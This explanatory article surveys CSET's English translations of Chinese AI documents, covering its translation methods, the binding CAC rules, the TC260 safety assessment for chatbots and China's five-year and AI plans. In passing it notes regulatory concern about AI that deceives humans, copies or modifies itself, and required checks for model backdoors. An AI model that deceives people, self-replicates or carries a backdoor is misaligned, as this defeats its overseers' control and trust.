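# CSET's English translations of Chinese AI laws, plans and strategy documents

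## What are the CSET translations, and how are they made?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Since 2019 it has published English translations of foreign documents on technology and security. Most of the originals are Chinese, though a few come from other countries. Many concern artificial intelligence (AI), including national plans, ministry notices, draft standards, white papers and military writings. The annual report *CSET at Five* (CSET, 2023) lists CSET's "greatest hits", which include China's 14th Five-Year Plan, the Chinese industrial program "Made in China 2025", Russia's national AI strategy and Israel's procedure for screening foreign investment.

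CSET says it translates foreign-language sources because they often hold information that American researchers and policymakers cannot reach without reading the language. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the founders wanted language skills in the team from the beginning, along with data skills, technical expertise and experience in national security. Translation started in the first year. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* on Chinese national strategies, a short guide to translations on that theme, includes an entry dated December 9, 2019, for a plan for "strategic emerging industries". China had published the original in November 2016, so at least some of the early effort went into translating older documents.

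### The people and the money

Ben Murphy, CSET's Translation Manager, runs the program. According to CSET's staff page *Ben Murphy*, he spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency as a linguist, analyst, editor, instructor, project manager and translation manager. He has a master's degree in East Asian studies from Harvard and studied in Taipei and in Fujian, on the Chinese mainland. Besides editing translations, he writes and reviews CSET research on China.

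Many of CSET's translations name an outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, as translator and Murphy as editor. These credits most likely mean that the firm drafts the English and Murphy revises it and is responsible for the published text. CSET refers to an "in-house translation team", but Murphy is the only person with a translation title on its list of data staff, and "in-house" describes the editing better than the first draft. He also seems to have written most of the footnotes. One gives "the opinion of CSET's translation manager", and another reports what CSET itself has or has not observed. Much of the consistency between translations therefore depends on his editing.

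Most of CSET's money has come from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that gave it seed funding and, in 2021, a second large grant. CSET's report on 2023 listed Open Philanthropy as the only donor in the band above $100 million. The next band, from $1 million to $6 million, included the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. Open Philanthropy was still alone at the top of the list in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It is absent from the 2025 list, which covers only gifts made that year. Google.org and the donor Craig Falls head that list, which also includes small sums from companies such as Apple and Nvidia. None of the lists links a gift to the translations. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, has been its interim executive director since September 2025.

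Critics could easily accuse the translations of bias, since a former CIA linguist edits them and American donors fund the work. Anyone who reads Chinese can check the wording for bias, because CSET links to an archived copy of the original and prints the Chinese beside many of the difficult terms. Bias in CSET's choice of documents is harder to check.

### How many translations there are

In its report on 2023, CSET said it had translated 510 documents, 192 of which were public. The other 318 were not on its website. The "500+ original source translations" in the director's letter in that report refer to all 510.

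The gap arises because CSET translates documents on demand, both for its own analysts and for outsiders, who can submit a request form on its website. A text that one analyst needs for one study may never go online. (CSET separately runs documents through machine translation in bulk.) The public catalogue therefore contains what somebody in or around Washington wanted to read and CSET then chose to publish. It is not a balanced sample of Chinese policy, and a document's absence is weak evidence that it is unimportant in China.

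A copy of the website's filter from April 2026 showed 231 translations. The comparable earlier figure is 192, not 510, so CSET added 39 public translations in a little over two years. That is slower than in 2023, when it published 25 or more. It is also hard to reconcile with the "dozens of translations" that CSET reported for 2024 alone, since even two dozen that year would leave at most 15 for the following sixteen months. The two counts may follow different rules, so the slowdown is only probable.

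### One translation, part by part

In October 2025 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party adopted its Proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, a list of priorities for 2026 to 2030. CSET's English translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), has the usual layout.

It opens with a paragraph by CSET on who approved the text, how much authority it has and what comes next. The title follows in English and Chinese, then the author and the source, which is given as the Xinhua News Agency, October 28, 2025. A note explains that Xinhua is China's state-run press agency. One link leads to the Chinese page on Xinhua's site and another to a copy archived at Perma.cc, so a reader can still check the English against the Chinese if the live page changes or disappears. The translation date, February 13, 2026, and the credits come next, with Etcetera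 as translator and Murphy as editor.

In the text, Chinese characters in parentheses follow many of the set phrases, and square brackets mark words that the translators added for sense, as in "[Chinese] standards". Many of the more than fifty footnotes explain slogans that Party members know by number, such as the "Two Establishes" (Xi Jinping's status as the core of the Party, and the guiding status of his thought). Others explain policy terms, such as the "low-altitude economy" (drones, helicopters, flying cars and the businesses around them). The Proposal calls on the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, to meet its centennial objectives by 2027, and CSET reports in a footnote that it has seen no authoritative statement of those objectives.

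All this is CSET's commentary and not part of the Chinese document, which matters to anyone quoting it. In a note on the "national strategic hinterland", for example, CSET names Sichuan as the main province that could supply the military in a war that threatened the coast, but the Proposal names no province there. CSET also mistakenly writes in the summary that the Party's Fifth Plenum approved the Proposal, while the translated text correctly has the Fourth Plenum, on October 23.

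Translating this carefully takes time. CSET's English translation is dated fifteen weeks after the Chinese publication, when the National People's Congress, China's parliament, was a few weeks away from considering the fuller "outline" of the plan. An earlier translation, of a 2021 plan for the big data industry, took between eleven and twelve weeks.

CSET's web page for the *Proposal* contains only the opening and the first five notes. The passages on AI, and the notes on the words discussed below, are in the PDF.

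### The kinds of document, and which of them bind anyone

CSET uses the same format for documents with very different legal force. The issuing body is a better clue to that force than the English title, which can mislead. "Interim measures" from a ministry sound tentative but usually bind companies from the day they take effect, while "legal guidelines" may be only a suggestion.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
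|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone within its scope |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's central government | Everyone within its scope, subject to the laws |
| Ministry rule, often with "measures" or "provisions" in the title | A ministry or agency, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China | Companies and people in that agency's field, subject to laws and regulations |
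| Standard | National standards bodies | Everyone concerned, if mandatory; if recommended, nobody directly, though a regulator or a contract can require it |
| Plan | The Party, the State Council, a ministry or a local government | Mainly officials, whose targets and budgets it shapes |
| White paper | Most often a research institute | Nobody |
| Scholars' proposal | Academics or a conference | Nobody |

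A draft for feedback, whatever its kind, binds no one until the issuing body adopts it, and the text may change before then.

The catalogue includes documents from most of these levels. CSET has translated an April 2018 Ministry of Education plan, with goals for AI talent and university courses up to 2030, and a local government's plan for "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between the civilian economy and the military. Plans like these set goals for officials. A company does not break the law by ignoring one, though it may miss out on subsidies. CSET has also translated the "proposed legal guidelines" on AI security from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which are not law. Other items set no rules but are useful as records, such as the 2022 budgets of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the China Association for Science and Technology, both in CSET's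 *Reports* listing.

The Party's Proposal does not fit the table well. CSET describes it as "highly authoritative" because Party organizations must follow it and the state's own plan is based on it, but it is not a law, and no court would apply it to a company. According to *Parsing China*, a City Journal magazine article on how to read Party documents, the more authoritative a document is, the more guarded its language. For example, the Proposal's passage on AI governance calls for better laws, policies, application specifications and ethical norms without specifying what any of them should contain.

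### Why CSET translated the Proposal again

Documents at this level usually have an official English version, as City Journal points out. Xinhua published one for the Proposal on October 28, 2025, the same day as the Chinese version. Murphy explains in the first footnote that he didn't rely on it because, in his opinion, it "glosses over much of the nuance of the Chinese version".

Murphy gives no example in that note, so the note alone doesn't support his view. Xinhua's title uses "Recommendations" and "Communist Party of China", the name the Party prefers, where CSET's uses "Proposal" and "Chinese Communist Party", but neither difference changes what the document asks for. The better evidence is in the later notes, where CSET explains how it has tried to keep Chinese distinctions that smooth English tends to lose.

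Two words for a strong country are a good case. *Dàguó* (大国) literally means "big country" or "great nation". *Qiángguó* (强国) means "strong nation" and ranks higher. CSET gives each word two English forms, one for general geopolitical standing and one for strength in a particular field:

| Chinese | General standing | In one field |
|---|---|---|
| 大国 *dàguó* | great power | power, as in "manufacturing power" |
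| 强国 *qiángguó* | world power | powerhouse, as in "manufacturing powerhouse" |

The scheme shows readers that the Chinese terms are ranked. A country that makes a great deal is a manufacturing power, while the Proposal calls for China to become a manufacturing powerhouse, as well as one in education, finance, agriculture, spaceflight and several other fields. Translating both words as "power" would hide the difference. The scheme's weakness is that ordinary English doesn't rank these terms, so few readers would guess that a "world power" outranks a "great power" without reading the footnotes. Other translators also render the same Chinese differently, and CSET lists "cyber superpower" and "network powerhouse" among the alternatives to its own "cyber powerhouse". A reader who sees all three in different reports could mistake them for separate goals.

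CSET sometimes chooses the less neutral translation. It translates 大国外交 as "great power diplomacy", while Chinese diplomats usually say "major-country diplomacy" in English. "Major country" sounds blander than "great power", which evokes a history of rivalry between empires, but it is arguably closer to the literal meaning that CSET itself gives.

### Safety or security

The most important word for a reader interested in AI is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). CSET says in two identical notes that the translator chooses whether to render it as "safety", "security" or "safety and security".

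In CSET's translation, the Proposal's section on innovation says China should strengthen "rule of law, ethics, integrity, and security in science and technology". A reader will think of stolen research, foreign spies and sabotage, and may conclude that Chinese laboratories are about to become more closed. If the translation said "safety" instead, the sentence would seem to concern laboratory accidents, dangerous experiments and perhaps AI systems that malfunction, and the same reader might see an opening for cooperation with foreign scientists. The Chinese sentence may well mean both. Ethics and integrity fit either reading, and CSET has no note at that point.

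Elsewhere the Proposal lists AI among the emerging fields in which China should build up its "national security" capacity. "National security" is the standard translation of the Chinese phrase, and a translator could hardly use anything else. But the list also includes ecology and nuclear energy, where accidents are at least as worrying as enemies. Readers who take "national security" to mean only armies and intelligence services will understand the item too narrowly.

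Translating 安全 as "safety and security" every time would not solve the problem, because it keeps the ambiguity even where the context has removed it. CSET does this repeatedly in the item on public safety, producing phrases such as "food and drug safety and security" and "production safety and security", where an English-speaking official would talk of food safety and workplace safety. The number of times "safety" occurs in an English version is therefore unreliable evidence of Beijing's priorities, since it partly reflects the translator's habits. Searching the archived Chinese for 安全 and reading each passage in context is slower but much more reliable.

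### "Intelligentization"

CSET translates 智能化 as "intelligentization", a word most English speakers won't know. The Chinese term adds an ending like "-ize" to the word for "intelligent", and it means building AI and related automation into an activity. The Proposal calls for the intelligentization of factories and service industries. The term also comes last in the military's series "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization".

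The argument for the awkward word is that it lets readers see that the Party uses the same Chinese term for both the factory and the army. They would miss this if the translation called the factory "smart" and the army "AI-enabled". "AI-enabled" could also overstate the role of AI, since an upgrade described by this term may consist largely of sensors and automated machinery. And because the word is so odd, readers can tell that it translates a Chinese policy term.

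One can object that "intelligentization" is hardly English and tells a newcomer almost nothing. It can also make ordinary modernization sound sinister. Readers who know the term from writing on Chinese warfare may see a military purpose in the "digitalization and intelligentization of service industries", which might only mean better booking software. A search for the word will also miss passages on the same subject, because where the Chinese has "intelligent" without the "-ization" ending, CSET writes "smart manufacturing" in one place and "unmanned intelligent combat forces" in another.

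The awkward rendering seems right for a reference text, which analysts return to when comparing passages. But in a briefing or a newspaper article, "building AI into manufacturing" would serve most readers better, with the Chinese term in parentheses.

### The glossary

Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* lets other translators reuse decisions like these. It is a public spreadsheet of more than 15,000 terms, which he maintains with support from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project that CSET launched in 2022. Each row has the Chinese term, an English translation (sometimes with alternatives), a note, the pronunciation and the date of the last change. Anyone may download the glossary and reuse it with credit for non-commercial purposes. The American Translators Association's Chinese division lists it among its terminology resources.

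The entries cover topics as varied as AI companies, missiles, diseases and Chinese talent programs. They also vary in how much work went into them. The entry for Shenzhen's "20+8" industries lists all 28 industries and technologies. The note on a housing and health project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reads, in full, "CAS thing." The entry for "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has no note and has not changed since July 2022.

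Murphy marks some translations as tentative. One is "360 Smart Brain", his name for an AI model from the internet company 360, whose website gives no English name for it. He notes that the *South China Morning Post* also calls it "Smart Brain". An analyst who copies such a name into a report will probably omit the word "tentative", and readers will then take the name for the company's own.

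## Which Chinese AI rules and standards can be read through CSET, and what do they require?

CSET has not translated the three rules that bind Chinese AI companies most directly, so English readers rely on other translators for those. CSET has mostly translated related texts, including the safety standards that companies test themselves against, ethics measures, several drafts and, since April 2026, the Cybersecurity Law. Its catalogue therefore includes detailed instructions for testing a chatbot but not the rule that requires companies to do so.

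Two other groups have translated most of the rules that CSET has not. DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, and China Law Translate is a website of unofficial translations of Chinese law.

### The three binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the drafting of all three, which are ministry rules.

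The first, in force since March 1, 2022, covers algorithms that choose, rank, generate or dispatch what people in mainland China receive online, such as video feeds and delivery jobs. The CAC issued it with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The standard English version is DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022). Platforms must let users turn off personalized recommendations and delete the tags about themselves. They may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices, steer minors toward addiction or generate fake news. The agencies removed an earlier draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

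The second rule concerns "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for using AI to make or alter text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) with the industry and police ministries, and they took effect on January 10, 2023. DigiChina has only the draft, translated by Creemers (2022) as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions*, and refers readers to China Law Translate for the final text.

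The third and best known are the interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued on July 10, 2023, and which took effect on August 15. The usual English translation is again China Law Translate's. CSET links to it in a footnote, and AGORA, a library of AI rules run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reprints it. AGORA also reprints China Law Translate's version of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*.

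The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in AGORA, make a provider legally responsible for generated content as its producer. The provider must use lawfully sourced data and models, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for any personal information in the training data. When it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures apply only to services offered to the mainland public, so a laboratory or company that uses a model internally is exempt. The authorities can block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

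### Filing, security assessment and labeling

All three rules use one filing procedure, which the 2022 provisions set out. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that can influence what the public thinks or bring people together to act. The steps are:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider enters its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish in an online system.
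2. The national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the entry. If not, it refuses and explains why.
3. The provider displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
4. It reports changes within 10 working days and, if it closes the service, cancels the filing within 20.

The deep synthesis provisions extend the filing procedure to companies that supply the underlying technology, according to the English text kept by CYRILLA, a database of digital law. A provider that files false materials loses its filing. In serious cases it also faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) and a suspension of updates, which would hurt a large platform more than the fine.

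Formally, this is a notification that providers make after launch, and officials check only that it is complete. Providers of generative AI services also submit the results of a safety assessment, which officials can judge on substance.

Both the 2022 provisions and the interim measures require this assessment "in accordance with" other state provisions, but neither lists what to test. Under the 2022 provisions, the CAC and other agencies can also carry out their own assessment and set a deadline for corrections.

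Since 2022, platforms that find unlabeled AI-generated material have had to label it before passing it on. The deep synthesis provisions then required the services that generate the material to label it, and Article 18 forbids anyone from deleting, altering or concealing the labels. The interim measures later applied the same labeling duty to generated images and video.

In March 2025 four agencies issued more detailed labeling measures. The law firm Sidley's website has an English version titled *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025), which is misleading because the measures are about attaching labels, not detecting fakes. A companion standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format of visible labels and of hidden labels in a file's metadata. It has been mandatory since September 1, 2025, according to *TC260 National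 AI Standards* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions.

### How a company tests a chatbot

On February 29, 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, specified the content that had been missing from the safety assessment. CSET published its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), five weeks later, having already translated TC260's draft of the *Basic Safety Requirements* (2023). The drafters included companies that would undergo the assessment, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI.

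The document is more accurately called "technical documentation", the term CSET used later, than a "standard", the term in CSET's introduction. It is not a law or a national standard, but it has force in practice because providers going through the filing procedure are told to run its tests and submit the report. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, also treats it as the benchmark for the assessment in Article 17 of the interim measures.

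The tests look for 31 risks, in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the state's image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
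| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorized use of a likeness | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers | 20 |

In its guide to these standards, CSET (2025) says they reflect Chinese leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. That is true of the first group, but compliance officers in any country would recognize most of the 31 risks. The political emphasis is clearer in the keyword list that providers use for filtering, which should have at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the other risks.

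Before collecting training data, the provider must sample each source, and it may not collect from a source if more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy information" (mainly the first 29 risks). After collection, it must check the data again against the same limit, then filter what remains with keywords, software classifiers and human spot checks. Each language and type of data needs several sources, and foreign data must be "reasonably matched" with domestic data. The provider may not use material that China blocks online.

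For the model itself, the provider builds three banks of questions. One, of at least 2,000 questions, tries to draw out all 31 risks. The second contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third at least 500 that it should answer. The thresholds for the whole assessment are:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks |
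| Training data, checked with keywords and classifiers | 10% of all data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers, checked separately by people, by keywords and by classifiers | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

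The last line stops a company from satisfying the censors by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics. The third bank has to include questions on China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a model must answer nearly all of them while still avoiding the 31 risks.

The thresholds are less strict than they look. A model can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The provider also writes the questions, which have no required level of difficulty, and may grade the answers itself, so two companies with the same score may have passed very different tests. The main check on honesty is personal responsibility, because at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, normally sign an in-house report.

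CSET's translation carefully distinguishes "shall" from "should", which matters here because only "shall" provisions count toward the overall result. The pass rates use "shall", but the 2,000-question minimum and the total of 10,000 keywords use "should", so a provider can miss them without harming its result. A provider that fails a "shall" provision is still found to "partially" meet the requirements, and it can explain itself or show that another measure achieves the same effect. The requirements do not specify what the regulator does with a partial result.

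Providers must let users keep their conversations out of the training data, for example through an option within four clicks of the main screen. A user who enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row, or five times in a day, faces measures such as suspension. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model must choose one that has been filed. Providers must also assess whether their supply of chips and software is secure.

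Providers must also pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This passage comes closest to Western debates about catastrophic risk, but it includes no test, sample or pass rate, so it is weak evidence that Chinese companies were checking for such dangers.

### From technical document to national standard

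In May 2024, TC260 released a draft national standard based on the document. CSET translated the draft that December as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is dated April 25, 2025, and took effect on November 1. CSET published its translation of the final version on May 28, 2026, as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), so readers no longer need the draft.

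The 31 risks and nearly all the numbers survived, but several provisions moved or disappeared:

| Provision | February 2024 | May 2024 draft | April 2025 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% pass rate for answers | Main text | Reference appendix | Main text |
| Other pass rates | Main text | Reference appendix | Reference appendix |
| Only filed third-party models | Main text | Absent | Absent |
| Attention to long-term risks | Main text | Absent | Absent |
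| Security of chip and software supply | Main text | Main text | Absent |
| Regular inspection of the model for backdoors | Absent | Absent | Main text |
| Rules for models that run on a user's device | Absent | Absent | Main text |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The final version also adds DeepSeek as a drafter and has a much longer appendix setting out which records an assessor should examine, how many to sample and what result to expect.

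A deletion from the standard does not necessarily mean that policy has changed. For example, the interim measures still encourage "safe and reliable chips", even though the standard leaves them out. The long-term risk clause has also been deleted, so citing it as a current requirement of this standard is out of date.

The "/T" in the number means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. But the standard's introduction links it to filing, testing and evaluation, and a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it even if the law doesn't require it to.

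Two companion standards, on data annotation and on training data, also date from April 2025. CSET has translated the drafts of both, but as of December 2025 it had not found a public copy of either final text.

### Ethics texts, local regulations, guidelines and laws

The remaining documents range from professors' suggestions to statutes.

| Document | Issuer and date | Binding? | English version |
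|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | Expert committee under the science ministry, September 2021 | No | CSET |
| General science ethics review measures | Science ministry and others, September 2023 | Yes | CSET, April 2025 |
| AI ethics measures, draft | Industry ministry and ten other bodies, August 2025 | No | CSET, May 2026 |
| AI ethics measures, final trial version | Industry ministry and nine other bodies, March 2026 | Yes | Unofficial; CSET was translating it in May 2026 |
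| Scholars' draft AI Law | Legal scholars, March 2024 | No | CSET, May 2024 |
| Shanghai and Shenzhen AI regulations | City legislatures, 2022 | Yes, within each city | CSET |
| Trustworthy AI white paper | CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, with the company JD.com, July 2021 | No | CSET |
| AI standardization guidelines | Industry ministry and others, final version July 2024 | Only as guidance for standards bodies | CSET, October 2025 |
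| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, October 2025 | Yes | CSET, April 2026 |
| Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law | The same Standing Committee, 2021 | Yes | DigiChina |

CSET's translation *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* gives general advice to people who manage, develop, supply or use AI, such as to accept responsibility and to neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks. The ethics measures turn such advice into a procedure and build on the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which cover research in general.

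The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) require a university or company whose AI work may pose ethical risks to send the project to its own ethics committee or to an outside service center. The application describes the algorithms, the data, the expected users and the possible misuse. At least five committee members normally meet, and they have 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. They review approved projects again at least once a year.

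Some projects need a second review by outside experts, with follow-ups every six months. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* lists three kinds: systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health; models that can mobilize public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake. A project can skip the second review if it goes through a filing or approval process that includes ethics requirements, such as those for generative AI.

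The ministries adopted the final version on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and it became widely known in April. It still singles out human-machine systems and opinion-shaping models, according to Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026). SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* warns against equating these categories with the risk classes in the EU's AI Act, because the Chinese categories only trigger a closer ethics review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has a full unofficial English text to use until CSET's version appears.

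CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) translates a draft by legal academics that first appeared on a law school institute's WeChat account. It is easy to mistake for law because it is written like a finished statute, and only the subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", identifies it as a proposal. Only some such drafts influence legislation. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) cites a 2005 scholars' draft on personal information, little of which is visible in the 2021 law. The same article discusses a rival AI law draft by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which would require a permit for any AI on a "negative list". Concordia AI, a consultancy, led the English translation of the rival draft.

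CSET lists the Shanghai and Shenzhen AI regulations, which are legislation but mainly promote the local industry. Shenzhen allows trials of low-risk AI products that meet international standards when no Chinese standards exist yet, and Shanghai provides for a list of minor violations that officials will not punish. Arnold & Porter's *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023) covers both alongside the CAC's rules. This is useful for a company operating in either city, but it can make the city regulations look more restrictive than they are.

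CAICT's white paper describes trustworthy AI in terms of five qualities: reliability and control, transparency, data protection, clear responsibility, and inclusiveness. It is useful as a record of how an influential institute was thinking before the binding rules arrived. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set targets of at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and participation in at least 20 international ones. The subjects ranged from chips to robots, and safety and governance made up one of six parts.

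The CAC's rules are based on national laws. The interim measures cite the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws as their basis and refer to them for penalties. The National People's Congress' amended *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) is the first of the three to have a general article on AI. In Article 20, the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms and monitor risks more closely. The article creates no new duties for companies on its own. Article 24 matters more in practice because it requires network products and services to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards. This covers the labeling standard but not the recommended standard on generative AI.

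The amendments took effect on January 1, 2026 (NPC Observer, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*). They also widened the law's reach abroad. According to Zhang (2026), in the Library of Congress report *China*, the old text held foreign parties responsible for grave harm to critical infrastructure, while the new Article 77 covers any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity.

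CSET produced its English version by adding the amendments to the 2016 text, and at least one cross-reference seems to have kept its old number. Article 36 adds to the duties in "Article 21", but that article now covers public education, and the intended duties are evidently in Article 23.

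## Which plans, industrial policies and military writings has CSET translated, and what do they show?

CSET has translated documents from every level of Chinese planning, from the Communist Party's Central Committee down to city offices. The Central Committee proposes priorities for the next five years. The central government turns them into a longer "outline", which the National People's Congress approves. Ministries then write plans for their sectors, and provinces and cities write their own.

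### The five-year plans

The 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) is the easiest to follow in English, because CSET translated both of the top documents and several sector plans. The CCP Central Committee's *Drawing Up the 14th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* (2020) contains no numerical targets and leaves them to later plans. (CSET's English title mistakenly gives "Long-Range Objectives for 2030" instead of 2035.) The Chinese government published the *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* in March 2021, and CSET published its translation in May. Despite its title, the *Outline* is the fullest version of the plan that China published. Unlike earlier five-year plans, it has a short section of objectives for 2035.

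The outline calls for advances in seven frontier fields: AI, quantum technology, semiconductors, brain-inspired technologies, genetics and biotechnology, clinical medicine and health, and the exploration of deep space, the deep earth, the deep sea and the poles (CSET, 2022). The list covers a large part of modern science, so AI's inclusion shows that it is a priority but not how much money it will get.

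The outline has relatively few numbers, and much of the detail is in the sector plans. A guide by CSET (2025) covers six:

| Sector plan | Period | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Big data | To 2025 | Easier access to data, better data security |
| National standards | To 2025 | Standards for specific technologies, closer to international ones |
| Transport technology | 2021–2035 | AI, blockchain and cloud computing in traffic and freight |
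| Technology market | To 2025 | Turning research into products, using foreign technology and talent |
| Education | 2024–2035 | Better AI teaching, AI tools in evaluation and policymaking |
| Agriculture | 2024–2035 | Food security, a more self-sufficient biotech industry |

China also issued a plan for the digital economy in this period. CSET's guide does not include it, though the guide covers only the translations CSET considers most noteworthy.

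Even the sector plans can be short on numbers, and the big data plan has very few. The most detailed ones CSET has translated are from the previous period, 2016–2020. For example, the plan for strategic emerging industries sets measurable goals for many high-tech industries and has an appendix naming the ministries responsible for each technology. As of October 2022, CSET had not seen a successor to that plan or to the science and technology innovation plan from the same period. China either did not write new versions or did not publish them, so outsiders have fewer targets to check.

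Older strategies can stay influential late in the period they cover. CSET did not translate "Made in China 2025" until March 2022. The program, launched in 2015, aimed to make ten manufacturing sectors more competitive and less dependent on foreign goods.

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on March 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Xinhua published the full outline the next day, as the Jamestown Foundation reports in *Five-Year Plan Focuses on Industrial System and Opening Up*. CSET has translated the Party's Proposal for the plan but probably not the outline, which was not among the translations CSET listed as its newest in October 2026. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, has published an English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Sinocism, a newsletter about China, has published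 a bilingual one, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, and credits the AI tool Claude Cowork with the translation and formatting.

### The 2017 AI plan and its translators

China's best-known AI plan, the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, is older than CSET. It came out in Chinese on July 20, 2017, and the American think tank New America published an English translation on August 1. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania.

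The translators first called the plan "Next Generation". In October 2018 Webster changed this to "New Generation", to match DigiChina's other writing, and left the rest of the translation as it was. "New" is the literal meaning of the Chinese, while "next" wrongly suggests technology that does not exist yet. Both names are still used. *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, a repost by the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, has "New" in the heading and "Next" in the introduction.

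CSET seems never to have made its own translation of the 2017 plan. In a translation from November 2025, it refers readers to New America's version of that plan, while the adjacent note refers them to CSET's own version of the 14th Five-Year Plan. CSET would probably have cited its own version of the 2017 plan too if it had one.

The 2017 plan has three stages:

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
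|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, world-leading in some areas | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

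The plan's most famous phrase is its 2030 goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". The English is more definite than the Chinese, which has no articles or plurals and uses a word that can mean either "main" or "major". CSET translated what is almost certainly the same phrase in a 2018 plan for universities as "the world's main AI innovation centers". China may therefore have meant to become one of a few leading centers. Its ambition was large on either reading, since the State Council also wanted to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

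The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. It wanted companies to take the lead in choosing technologies and setting commercial standards, while the government planned, regulated and provided support.

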